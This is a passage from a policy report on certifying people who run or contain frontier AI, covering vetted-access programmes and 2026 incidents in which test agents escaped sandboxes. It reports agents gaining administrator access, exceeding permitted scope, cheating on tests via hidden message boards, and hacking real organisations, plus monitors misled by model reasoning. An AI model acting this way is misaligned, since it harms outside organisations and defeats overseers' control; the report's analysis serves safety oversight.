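The difference could matter in a warehouse. Suppose the software reliably detects a forklift too close to a worker in daylight but misses it when a stack of pallets blocks the camera. A safety manager needs to discover this before removing a human spotter. The first module may teach managers how to find such failures, but the company that writes the course also sells the software, and the course's other modules encourage managers to adopt this kind of system. Someone could finish the course without having to find a missed hazard.

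### Cloud companies and professional bodies

Google and Amazon have offered exams in building and using AI on their cloud platforms. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, tests people on AI governance, which includes the laws, policies and risk assessments that apply to a company's AI systems. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security managers, has one credential for auditing AI and another for managing its security.

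Employers should check the accreditation of these credentials separately because, as with crane certifiers, an accreditor may have approved an organisation's older certifications without assessing its new one in AI.

In the table, "not established" means that the point is unconfirmed. The credential may still have an expiry date or an accreditor.

| Issuer and credential | What it covers | How people earn it | Validity | Outside accreditation |
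|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: four Claude certifications | Using Claude, building applications, designing systems | Supervised exam with identity check | 12 months, according to Udemy | None named |
| OpenAI: academy badges | The content of one course | Course and assessment, 80% to pass | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI: full certification, as planned in 2025 | Practical AI skills at work | Courses and a hands-on project | Not established | Not established |
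| Google and Amazon: cloud AI exams | Building and using AI on the company's platform | Exam | Not established | Not established |
| IAPP: AI governance | Law, policy and risk management | Exam | Not established | Not established |
| ISACA: AI audit and AI security management | Auditing AI systems, managing their security | Exam | Not established | Not established |
| Protex AI: AI-Ready EHS Leader | Using AI in workplace safety | Online course, no exam named | None named | None named |

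An employer would struggle to compare these credentials. FE News' *What does Credible AI Competence Actually look like* argues that providers all define AI competence differently, and that regulated qualifications would fix this. Its author works for The AI Board, which awards AI qualifications and would gain from that solution, but the table supports his description of the problem.

### Certificates for organisations

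Companies also advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers matters such as who is responsible for a system and how the organisation assesses risks and corrects problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those organisations, including the competence of their auditors.

Neither standard certifies operators. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation decides what competence its staff need and keeps evidence that they have it. An auditor might find the training records in good order without watching an engineer stop a runaway agent. Training companies sell personal credentials for auditing against the standard, but these don't cover running a model.

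### Who gets the most capable functions

Some requests to an AI model look the same whether they come from a defender or a criminal. A security tester might ask for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to prove to a client that the flaw is serious, and a thief could ask for the same code. Developers block many such requests by default and relax the blocks for users they have vetted.

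Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply for it.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with permission in order to find weaknesses. It normally covers up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access is for tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users.

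OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing. OpenAI requires an additional approval for GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised security models.

In biology, OpenAI vets organisations that want fewer restrictions on its general models. It has a separate process for its specialised life-science models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* divides this process into a Discovery tier for everyday scientific work and a Research tier for frontier work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs biologists to a similar process, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

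| | Anthropic, cyber | OpenAI, cyber | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | Identity check; individuals must be adults and use a hardware security key | Verifiable identity |
| Employer | Name, address and registration number | Details of the organisation | Affiliation and authority to apply |
| Purpose | Description of the security work | Description of the defensive work | Research that fits the institution's mission |
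| Skill | Some evidence needed for Red Team Access | Organisation may have to describe its capabilities | No test listed |
| Who decides | Anthropic, working with the US government on the top tier | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| After a refusal | Reapply after seven days | Retry if offered; support staff can't overturn the result | For GPT-Rosalind, follow the decision notice or contact support |

### What the vetting shows about skill

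These programmes mainly establish who applicants are and what they intend to do. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* says the company's checks help distinguish credible, well-governed users from people with no legitimate scientific need. That standard could admit an unskilled biologist at a respected institute but would exclude a highly skilled one working alone.

Anthropic's Red Team tier emphasizes skill the most. A company's in-house team can submit security certifications as evidence, including the OSCP, whose exam requires candidates to break into practice computers. It can instead submit published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. A small testing firm that lacks stronger proof, such as an accreditation in its own name, must have at least two certified testers.

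The approval then covers the firm's whole named team, so two certified testers could be enough to cover dozens of colleagues who have never passed such an exam. The firm must also carry out background checks and meet other security requirements, but these don't test whether each person can do the work.

Supervising an AI that hacks also takes different skills from hacking. An experienced tester who can break into a client's server may have less practice at noticing that an agent has used a shared password to move from that server into another company's network, or at stopping it in time. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. That approval defines what the agent may attack, but the tester still has to keep the agent within those limits.

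### Refusals

An AI developer can refuse access to a fully competent applicant for security or political reasons, which an examination of the applicant couldn't settle. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the grounds Anthropic considers, including the risk that a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

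In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledged that the company expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. Under the current instructions, refused applicants can reapply after seven days. Reapplying helps someone who can supply better evidence, but it does little for someone who thinks the reviewer misjudged the evidence they already sent, unless a different person looks at it.

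OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised but told them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. Rechecking everyone was reasonable if the fault had let unsuitable people in, but a legitimate user could still lose a working tool because of OpenAI's mistake and have no way to contest the new result.

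In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user says they lost their approved access after more than a month because of a technical issue. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another user says Anthropic's programme accepted them at once, while OpenAI's rejected their personal application. Both accounts are unverified. The second illustrates that approval by one developer doesn't carry over to the other, but it would not prove that either company was wrong, since their rules differ.

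### Is this a vendor-only credential?

Vetted access resembles a vendor-only credential in that only the developer can grant it and, for most tiers, nobody outside the company reviews the standard or the decisions. Anthropic's Specialized Access is an exception because the US government is involved in reviewing applications, although that is different from accrediting the process.

The developers don't present their programmes as a legal requirement or as certification of a person's competence. A refused tester can use a general model, conventional tools or another developer's programme. Refusal matters more if one model is far ahead of the rest, or if clients start to demand it. Mondoo, a security company, has already published a blog post about Anthropic's programme, with its own acceptance stated in the post's web address. Customers could easily take such an announcement as proof of skill,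 even though the lowest tier doesn't require the evidence of skill that Red Team applicants supply.

The incentives also differ from those behind a product certificate. A vendor that trains surgeons gains when more of them pass, whereas an AI developer earns revenue from each user it admits but could lose far more than a user paid if that user attacks a hospital with its model. The developer may therefore be too strict as well as too lenient. Excessive caution harms the defenders it wrongly refuses and the people whose systems they protect.

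### Why the developer might keep the decision

Like other vendors, an AI developer knows its product before outsiders do and can change its rules as soon as the product changes. It can also decide quickly. Anthropic, for example, aims to answer applications for its lowest tier within two days, which a committee of outside experts would find hard to match.

Anthropic can also monitor how people use its models after it approves them. It normally requires users in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access when it sees a violation. A certification body would usually hear about misconduct only after somebody complained.

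Secrecy also has some value, because if OpenAI told every failed applicant which check had caught them, an impostor would know what to forge next. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that vetting won't prevent all misuse and that it works alongside other safeguards. Some safeguards reduce the number of people who need vetting. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can instruct the model directly. Anthropic's Claude Security product therefore scans a customer's code and returns findings and suggested repairs, but doesn't let the customer use the scanning model for anything else. The NRC uses similar reasoning when it relaxes operator licensing for reactors that can cope with an accident unaided.

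These arguments justify letting developers make the first decision and cut off access in an emergency, but they are much weaker reasons for making developers the only judges of their own refusals. An outside reviewer could see the evidence in confidence, tell the applicant only the result, and report how often the developer had been wrong. That would keep the details of the checks confidential while giving wrongly refused defenders a way to appeal.

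### Efforts to build outside recognition

The UK government has tried to create an AI assurance profession, whose members would check other organisations' AI systems. In a September 2025 roadmap, it proposed a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, with professional certification or registration as a later goal. The consortium's progress since then is unclear.

A recognised profession would be useful beyond the UK. For example, an agreed qualification would make it much easier to apply Illinois's requirement that large developers hire competent auditors. A code of ethics alone wouldn't do this, because an honest auditor can still lack the skill to find a flaw in a developer's controls.

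ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, is an established starting point for organisations that test AI models. A laboratory must set competence requirements for its staff, authorise them to do particular work and, where possible, compare its results with those of other laboratories. Two chemistry laboratories can compare results by analysing samples from the same batch. AI evaluators would find this harder because a developer may update the model between tests or give one evaluator more access than another. They would need to agree on the model version, the tools and the safeguards in place before they could infer much about their competence from a difference in results.

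### Running or containing a frontier system

Going by their issuers' descriptions, none of the credentials in the first table tests whether someone can run or contain a frontier system. Anthropic's architect exams probably come closest to testing the ability to run one, since they cover the design of systems in which Claude acts as an agent. But they are for people who build on a finished model at a customer's company, and designing such a system is a different skill from controlling it when it fails.

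The security certifications that Anthropic accepts include practical tests, and some of what they teach would help an incident responder. An exam in containment would have to go further. Candidates might face a live simulation in which several agents have obtained a working password. They would be assessed on whether they can cut off every agent, cancel the password and preserve the records without shutting down unrelated services, and would fail if they stopped the agents but left the password working.

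## Would credentials for staff reduce the risks of frontier AI?

Requiring staff to pass an exam in containing AI agents would be worthwhile only if their competence makes a real difference to whether frontier systems do harm. There was little public evidence on this until 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and some of the companies involved described what their staff had done beforehand. These incidents show which mistakes a better-qualified person might have avoided. There are too few of them to show whether credentials would lower the accident rate, a question that decades of crane data have not settled for crane operators either.

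The companies wrote most of these accounts about themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside investigation of the OpenAI case, carried out at the company's offices over a total of six days. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied how the agents behaved, so the account of what the staff did still comes from OpenAI.

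### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test.

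Staff had several chances to notice a problem. OpenAI reports that its agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal service in May, and that an internal team saw this later that month, along with cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the security test and the agents' improvised message board, then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

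A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage of the internal service. Responders took the service offline after finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, then rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

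The advice on 27 June looks like an individual error, but the staff who gave it did not lack technical skill. They correctly worked out what the agents were doing, then misjudged how serious it was. They probably had no clear rule to follow, since OpenAI has only now begun to define which behaviours require escalation and who may end a run.

Stopping that run might also have achieved little. When OpenAI shut down and rebuilt the service in July, the agents found another way out within days. To prevent the attack, someone would have had to see that agents were sharing methods, and that some of the models had been in training while the message board and a route to the internet were both open. Training may have encouraged the behaviour in other ways too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a run in which models sometimes earned rewards after exploiting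 parts of their environment, a problem that nobody on an overnight shift could have fixed.

### A sandbox that neither company checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January. All four happened in test environments built by Irregular, a contractor that several developers pay to assess their models' hacking ability.

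Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, and neither company noticed for months. In one exercise, the made-up company Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, so Claude attacked the real website.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the contractor's side. Its engineers normally check that an invented company name does not belong to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known domain. Developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. The harmful behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, and the logs were already full of the hacking the exercise called for, so even a skilled reviewer could have missed it.

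A skilled engineer could much more easily have checked whether the sandbox was sealed before starting. The name clash would then have done no harm. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the setup of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Those were choices about the whole programme that a tester on a particular job could not have reversed.

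*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (Semafor, 2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also got onto the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with the same contractor, Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson traced Meta's case to the problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Irregular regards the later disclosures as the same underlying issue rather than as materially separate incidents. That fairly describes the cause, but it also means that one faulty set-up affected several of the world's largest developers.

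In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks its models reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the targets were real, and pursued a narrow task recklessly. Researchers re-ran parts of the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model still carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admits that it put too much weight on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

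### Late notice to Australia

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a portal holding statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines and had already been refused certain data. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, though apparently no personal records.

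OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and took 30 days to tell the Australian government. It sent its message to a publicly listed address that, according to Infobae, somebody checks once a day. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that staff had seen it as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the government as well.

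OpenAI has since improved a good deal without certifying anyone. It now notifies affected organisations even when it doesn't fully understand what happened, and an alarm sounds if a model in testing uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. When an agent got into a New South Wales government system, OpenAI told the government within 48 hours. One case proves little, but it suggests that a clear rule and a working alarm did more to speed up notification than extra knowledge would have.

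### Sorting the causes

| Incident | Individual error | Missing procedure | Management decision | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | On-call staff advised against stopping the run | No settled trigger for escalating or stopping | Resuming tests two days after finding a serious compromise | Agents cheated, cooperated and left the sandbox |
| Anthropic and Irregular | The name check missed a real website | No effective check of the sandbox before runs; set-up not clearly agreed | Relying on one layer of defence and reviewing only samples | Models discounted signs that targets were real, or attacked them anyway |
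| OpenAI and Medicare | Staff wrote to a general technical address | No settled standard for telling outsiders | Waiting for more facts | Agent entered a portal after a refusal |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. For example, engineers may have resumed the tests on 7 July as a routine step, without a decision by senior managers. Irregular's part in the second row also applies to Meta's case, but Meta's own part is less clear.

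Model behaviour contributed to every incident, and none of the individual errors would have done much harm alone. This is an argument against a credential that tests only whether a person can do an assigned task, but a weaker one against a credential that also teaches people which procedures to insist on. A well-trained test engineer would ask for someone to try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before a hacking exercise starts, even if the company had no written rule requiring it.

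### The case for credentials

Credentials could give developers and contractors a common minimum standard. In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices, including verifying the sandbox before every evaluation, confirming that each task can be solved in principle, stating what is off limits and monitoring runs as they happen. Anthropic can impose these practices only on its own partners. An engineer at Irregular might work for Anthropic and another developer in the same week, under different rules. A certification that all developers recognised would give the engineer one standard to learn and each developer some evidence about people it does not employ.

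A credential could also improve how staff respond to alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a genuine warning and let the run continue. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed training environments that automated monitors had correctly flagged as flawed. An examiner could give candidates past alerts with known outcomes and count the dangerous ones they dismiss and the harmless ones they escalate. This would more directly test the kind of judgement that failed in June than questions about how a sandbox works would.

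Supporters of credentials also want a named person on every shift who has the authority to stop work. OpenAI has moved in this direction by letting staff who receive its most severe alerts end an experiment. These staff should also pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, a severe alert like the one on 27 June should have led to a pause, because the staff knew that the activity was real. Their authority comes from the rule rather than a certificate, but a legal requirement for a qualified person on duty, like the one for large waste incinerators, would still stop a company from leaving the post empty or filling it with someone who doesn't understand the alerts.

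A personal licence could also protect someone who refuses an unsafe order, as a pilot's licence can. If a contractor's manager told a licensed engineer to start a test before she had finished checking the sandbox, and she refused, he couldn't give the job to an unlicensed colleague instead. Whistleblower laws would help her more after she complained than when she had to refuse. However, the companies' accounts of the 2026 incidents mostly describe people misjudging warnings rather than resisting orders. Licensed operators also don't always speak up, as the sleeping crews at Peach Bottom showed.

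### The case against

Examiners need to know the right answers, and in this field those can change quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic would have agreed with a candidate who explained Claude's attacks as an honest mistake about a simulation. By September, it would have considered that answer incomplete at best. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, had its own incident when Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. It is hard to say what a certified person should know if specialists are still being surprised.

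Much of what failed in 2026 was not new. Engineers already knew to test a barrier before relying on it, avoid sharing passwords widely and tell victims promptly. OpenAI lists isolation, strong authentication and giving each program as few permissions as possible among the fundamentals that still matter. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, although it doubts that this will hold as models improve. An exam that covered this older knowledge and left out disputed theories about why models misbehave would be easier to defend. But it would miss some of what OpenAI's staff most needed in June, which was to recognise that the agents had become more dangerous by cooperating.

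Skills in this field may also go out of date within months. In the month after disclosing its incidents, Anthropic built a new real-time monitor for its tests and moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. Many such changes would happen during a five-year certification like the one for incinerator operators. Frequent renewal would help, as would testing general principles separately from particular tools, but both take time and money. If the exam changes every few months, the certifier also has little chance to find out whether it predicts good work.

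Qualified people are also scarce. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its defences were falling behind, it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If the law had required each of them to pass an exam first, the improvements would have come later. Letting newcomers work under a certified colleague, as the US Department of Defense does, would reduce the delay, but the colleague's time is also scarce. A compulsory credential could therefore make a company less safe in an emergency that requires extra staff.

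Large companies would find credential requirements easier to meet. They could pay for exams, give staff time to study and lend experts to the committee that writes the standard, which would then tend to reflect how large companies work. Irregular, which has raised $80 million according to ComplexDiscovery, could probably meet the requirements. A university group that tests models might stop testing, leaving fewer outsiders to check the developers. A common economic objection to licensing is that it protects those already in a trade. A regulator could reduce this effect by paying the fees of non-profit testers or by requiring credentials only for dangerous tests, though small groups may want to run those tests too.

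### When AI does the monitoring

People are handing much of this work to AI, and this is the objection to credentials that will probably grow most with time. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan had flagged. Information Age reports that OpenAI is using its models to help review around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. No team of certified reviewers could read even a small fraction of this. If AI systems select which transcripts a person sees, certifying the person does not test the AI systems, which are the main monitor.

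But AI monitors make mistakes that people then have to catch. Anthropic's first search used an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, including one containing the fourth incident. Some new monitors that the company tested on the old incidents failed to flag the worst one because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's analysts had made much the same mistake in July. As AI takes over the routine reading, fewer people will be involved, but each will make decisions that affect many more agents. That is a reason to examine those people carefully, although on different skills from the ones their predecessors needed.

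A personal credential could also make staff less willing to admit errors. Anthropic describes its investigation as a blameless postmortem, in which people can say what went wrong without fear of punishment. An engineer who might lose her licence has a reason to keep quiet about a sandbox she forgot to check. American aviation has reduced this problem with a confidential reporting system for pilots, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A credential for AI staff would need similar protection from the start, because investigators depend on the people who were there to explain decisions that logs don't record.

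On this evidence, requiring credentials for everyone who works on frontier models would be a mistake. Most of these workers cannot start or stop a dangerous test, and their shared knowledge is too unsettled to base an exam on. The case for credentials is much stronger for people who build environments for testing hacking and similar abilities, and for those who respond when an agent escapes. Their errors can hurt outsiders within hours, and much of what they need to know is already familiar from computer security. Even for them, a credential would do little unless their employers also gave them clear rules for when to stop a run and the authority to follow those rules.

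### Who else could the law hold to account?

Credentials for staff compete with other proposals, which place the duty on companies, senior managers, users or the AI itself.

| Proposal | Causes from 2026 that it could address | Causes that it would largely miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing the developer or model | Unsafe resumption of tests, thin defences, missing rules on sandbox checks and notice | A poor judgement on one shift |
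| Named managers, with staff certified by their firm | Weak oversight of contractors, unclear authority to stop, late notice | Model behaviour; errors by a contractor's staff outside the scheme |
| Licence for users | None of those in these incidents | All of them |
| Testing the AI as an operator | Cheating, recklessness, leaving the sandbox | Open internet connections, late notice |

### Licensing the developer or the model

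Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argue that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that such abilities can spread quickly. They want governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly by licensing the development or deployment of frontier models. On this view, regulators mainly need to decide whether a company should train or release a model at all, and examining its engineers individually would not settle that.

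A developer's licence could have addressed much of what went wrong in 2026. A regulator could have barred OpenAI from testing models' hacking ability until it had shown that its sandbox was sealed, or required it to get approval before resuming the tests on 7 July. A licence required only for releasing a model would have come too late, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was, according to OpenAI, an internal prototype that it never intended to release. The licence would have to cover training and testing, where regulators have the least experience and companies have the most to keep secret.

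Australia is moving towards imposing duties on companies. In November 2026 its government accepted the recommendations of a review of the Medicare case and said it would make incident reports and model evaluations compulsory, according to Infobae. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that a new regulator would enforce safety standards and that officials will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. A deadline for reports would directly address OpenAI's 30-day delay, and would apply whether or not the person who found the problem held a certificate.

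Company licences would not make staff credentials redundant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses both the plant and its operators, because a well-designed plant can still have a badly prepared crew. A regulator could also make a developer's licence depend on having competent staff and leave the developer to show how it assesses their competence.

### Named managers, as in UK finance

UK banks have worked under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime since 2016. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking standards complained that senior bankers could escape blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to a collective decision. Under the regime, regulators approve senior managers before they take up their posts, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable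 steps to prevent it. The bank itself must certify at least once a year that staff below this level whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them.

One case under this regime closely resembles what happened between Anthropic and Irregular. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer at TSB Bank, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised a supplier before a 2018 computer migration that left customers unable to use their accounts. A comparable rule for AI would have made a named person at each developer responsible for knowing whether the contractor's sandbox was sealed. Another manager would have been responsible for telling Australia about the Medicare access, and would have found it harder to use "we wanted more facts" as an excuse because their own job would have been at stake.

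This approach fits the 2026 causes better than a staff exam, because many of them lay in procedures and management decisions. It also lets each company adapt its certification as its models change. But the employer judges its own staff, as it would under the proposed drone rule, and has a reason to pass them. Certification has critics even in finance, where the UK Treasury proposed in 2025 to remove it from legislation so that regulators could replace it with something lighter. Personal liability can also make managers too cautious. For example, they may wait for a lawyer's approval before warning a victim.

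### A licence for users

Supporters of an "AI driver's licence" compare powerful AI to cars. Anyone can buy a car, but drivers must show that they know the rules and can control it before driving on public roads. Similarly, people would have to learn about a system's errors and risks before using its most powerful functions.

Requiring customers to pass a test would have made no difference to the incidents of 2026, because the developers and their contractor were running the agents. It might prevent some careless use, such as a small business giving an agent its bank password. It would be less useful against deliberate attacks, since a skilled criminal could pass. OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetted-access programmes, which are based mainly on identity and purpose, are better suited to that problem.

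### Testing the AI as an operator

If an AI agent does an operator's work, a regulator could examine the agent. An agent can take the same test thousands of times, which no human candidate could, and a failure harms nobody if the test is secure. Examining agents is the only one of these proposals that deals directly with model behaviour, the cause that all the incidents shared.

Anthropic's follow-up work shows how such a test might tell models apart. Its researchers built a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, so a well-behaved model would have to give up. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but an examiner would presumably still fail a crane operator who swung the load over people in 30% of tests.

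The results are hard to apply outside the test, though. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better in a real system. They might also behave worse in situations that nobody has thought to test. Anthropic's examinations of Mythos 5 before its release gave no indication of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated.

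A pass would also apply only to the set-up that the examiner used. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise its surroundings during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. An agent certified with them could be far more dangerous without them, much as a crane operator's certification is weak evidence of skill on a machine with a different boom. Developers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the model, its instructions or its tools.

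Someone also has to run these tests safely. The attacks on Hugging Face and on the organisations in Anthropic's report all began as tests of what a model could do. If regulators demand more such tests, developers and contractors will need more people who can build a sealed environment, recognise when an agent is leaving it and shut the agent down. Those people would need to be competent whichever of the other proposals a government adopted.

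## How should a certification scheme for frontier AI operators be built?

A first scheme should cover only test supervisors, the people in charge of test environments in which AI agents use tools such as a web browser or a command line. A test supervisor decides whether the environment is safe to start, watches the run and can stop it. Governments should start with supervisors rather than incident responders. Mistakes in both jobs hurt outsiders quickly, but responders usually begin work after an agent has escaped, while a supervisor can prevent the escape by finding a gap in the environment's security beforehand.

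This section proposes a detailed scheme, with numbers meant as starting points for a trial. Parts of it come from proposals for groups other than operators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends an accreditation programme for the auditors of frontier developers, with a basic tier and endorsements for specialists. Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) lists staff among the things an independent body can certify, and says governments should decide what certification is for. *The AI Driver’s Licence* proposes licensing people who use advanced AI.

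A reader's comment on *The AI Driver's Licence* objects that such a licence would test obedience to a committee's arbitrary rules and help companies block competitors. A scheme for supervisors could have the same problems, so it needs a practical exam and a statement of what result would end the scheme.

### What the supervisor has to do

The certification body should begin with a job-task analysis. Copying the syllabus of an existing security certification would be quicker, but most of these certifications cover how people attack and defend networks, and a supervisor also has to recognise when an AI agent is misusing a test.

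The 2026 incidents suggest a first list of tasks. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Stage | Task | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Try to reach the internet from inside, including through shared services | Agents had no direct access, but a service that supplied them with software did |
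| Before a run | Find out which test problems may be impossible | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems agents discussed on their message board |
| During a run | Investigate failed attempts to get out | The rebuilt service rejected three requests to outside addresses, and agents got through 35 hours later |
| At handover | Pass on behaviour that nobody has explained | One team saw the message board in May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it |
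| After an alarm | Stop the agents, cancel their access and keep the logs | Agents had created two administrator accounts |
| Before a restart | Get evidence that similar routes are closed too | Staff blocked the known route to administrator access, and agents found another way to the internet |

Accidents mainly reveal the tasks that people got wrong, so analysts should also watch ordinary shifts. They should interview supervisors from several developers and contractors, as well as staff from organisations that AI agents have attacked, who may care more about how soon they are told of an attack. ISO/IEC 17024 already requires that no single interest dominate this work.

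Hindsight can also distort the list. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". To find out which signals a good supervisor would have acted on at the time, analysts could disguise the June logs, mix them with logs from harmless runs and ask experienced people where they would have stopped each run.

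### What is common and what is local

A core certification should cover what every supervisor needs to understand, including network isolation, passwords and permissions, the ways agents cheat, and how to preserve evidence. Each developer has its own monitoring screens, on-call list and method of stopping a run. OpenAI, for example, is building a tool to halt tests by workload, agent type or task. The employer should teach and test this local knowledge, then record the result as a site endorsement.

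A supervisor needs both a core certification and a company-specific qualification before taking charge alone. This resembles the division between a crane operator's certification and the employer's evaluation. A core certification alone could leave someone in charge who does not know how to stop a run on that company's system. A separate certification for each developer would avoid that, but would bring back most of the problems of a vendor-only credential.

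### The written exam and the simulated shift

The written exam has 60 questions on the core subjects. A question might describe a sealed environment whose agents can install software from an internal server, and ask what the supervisor should check before starting. The correct answer is whether the agents can make that server send requests to the internet. A practical exam alone would test judgement better but cover far fewer subjects.

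Candidates then run a mock test environment for two four-hour sessions. They check it, start it, take a handover and deal with faults the examiners have planted. The agents' actions come from scripted recordings that change depending on what the candidate does. Live agents would be more realistic, but they would make the exam itself a dangerous test, and each candidate would face a different one.

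Candidates should take the exam with an AI monitor, as they would have at work. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that licensing rules cannot describe what a credential means when the licensed person did not produce the substance of the work. It suggests certifying particular AI-assisted workflows rather than the practitioner as a whole. A scheme for supervisors can apply part of this idea by examining the person and the monitor together. The monitor should miss some of the planted faults and raise some false alarms, so that a candidate who accepts whatever it reports will fail.

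Examiners score candidates on detecting, escalating and stopping each fault. Suppose agents start leaving one another notes in folder names, as OpenAI's did after the July rebuild. The candidate has to notice the notes, tell the right person which agents are involved and what they can access, and pause the run in time. The fault counts as handled only if the candidate does all three, because adding up separate marks would let someone who writes excellent reports pass without stopping any faults.

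The time limit for a candidate to respond should depend on the fault. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so agents could keep working for an hour without anyone missing a target. Half an hour is a reasonable limit for an ambiguous alert, but a candidate who sees an agent on the open internet should stop it within five minutes.

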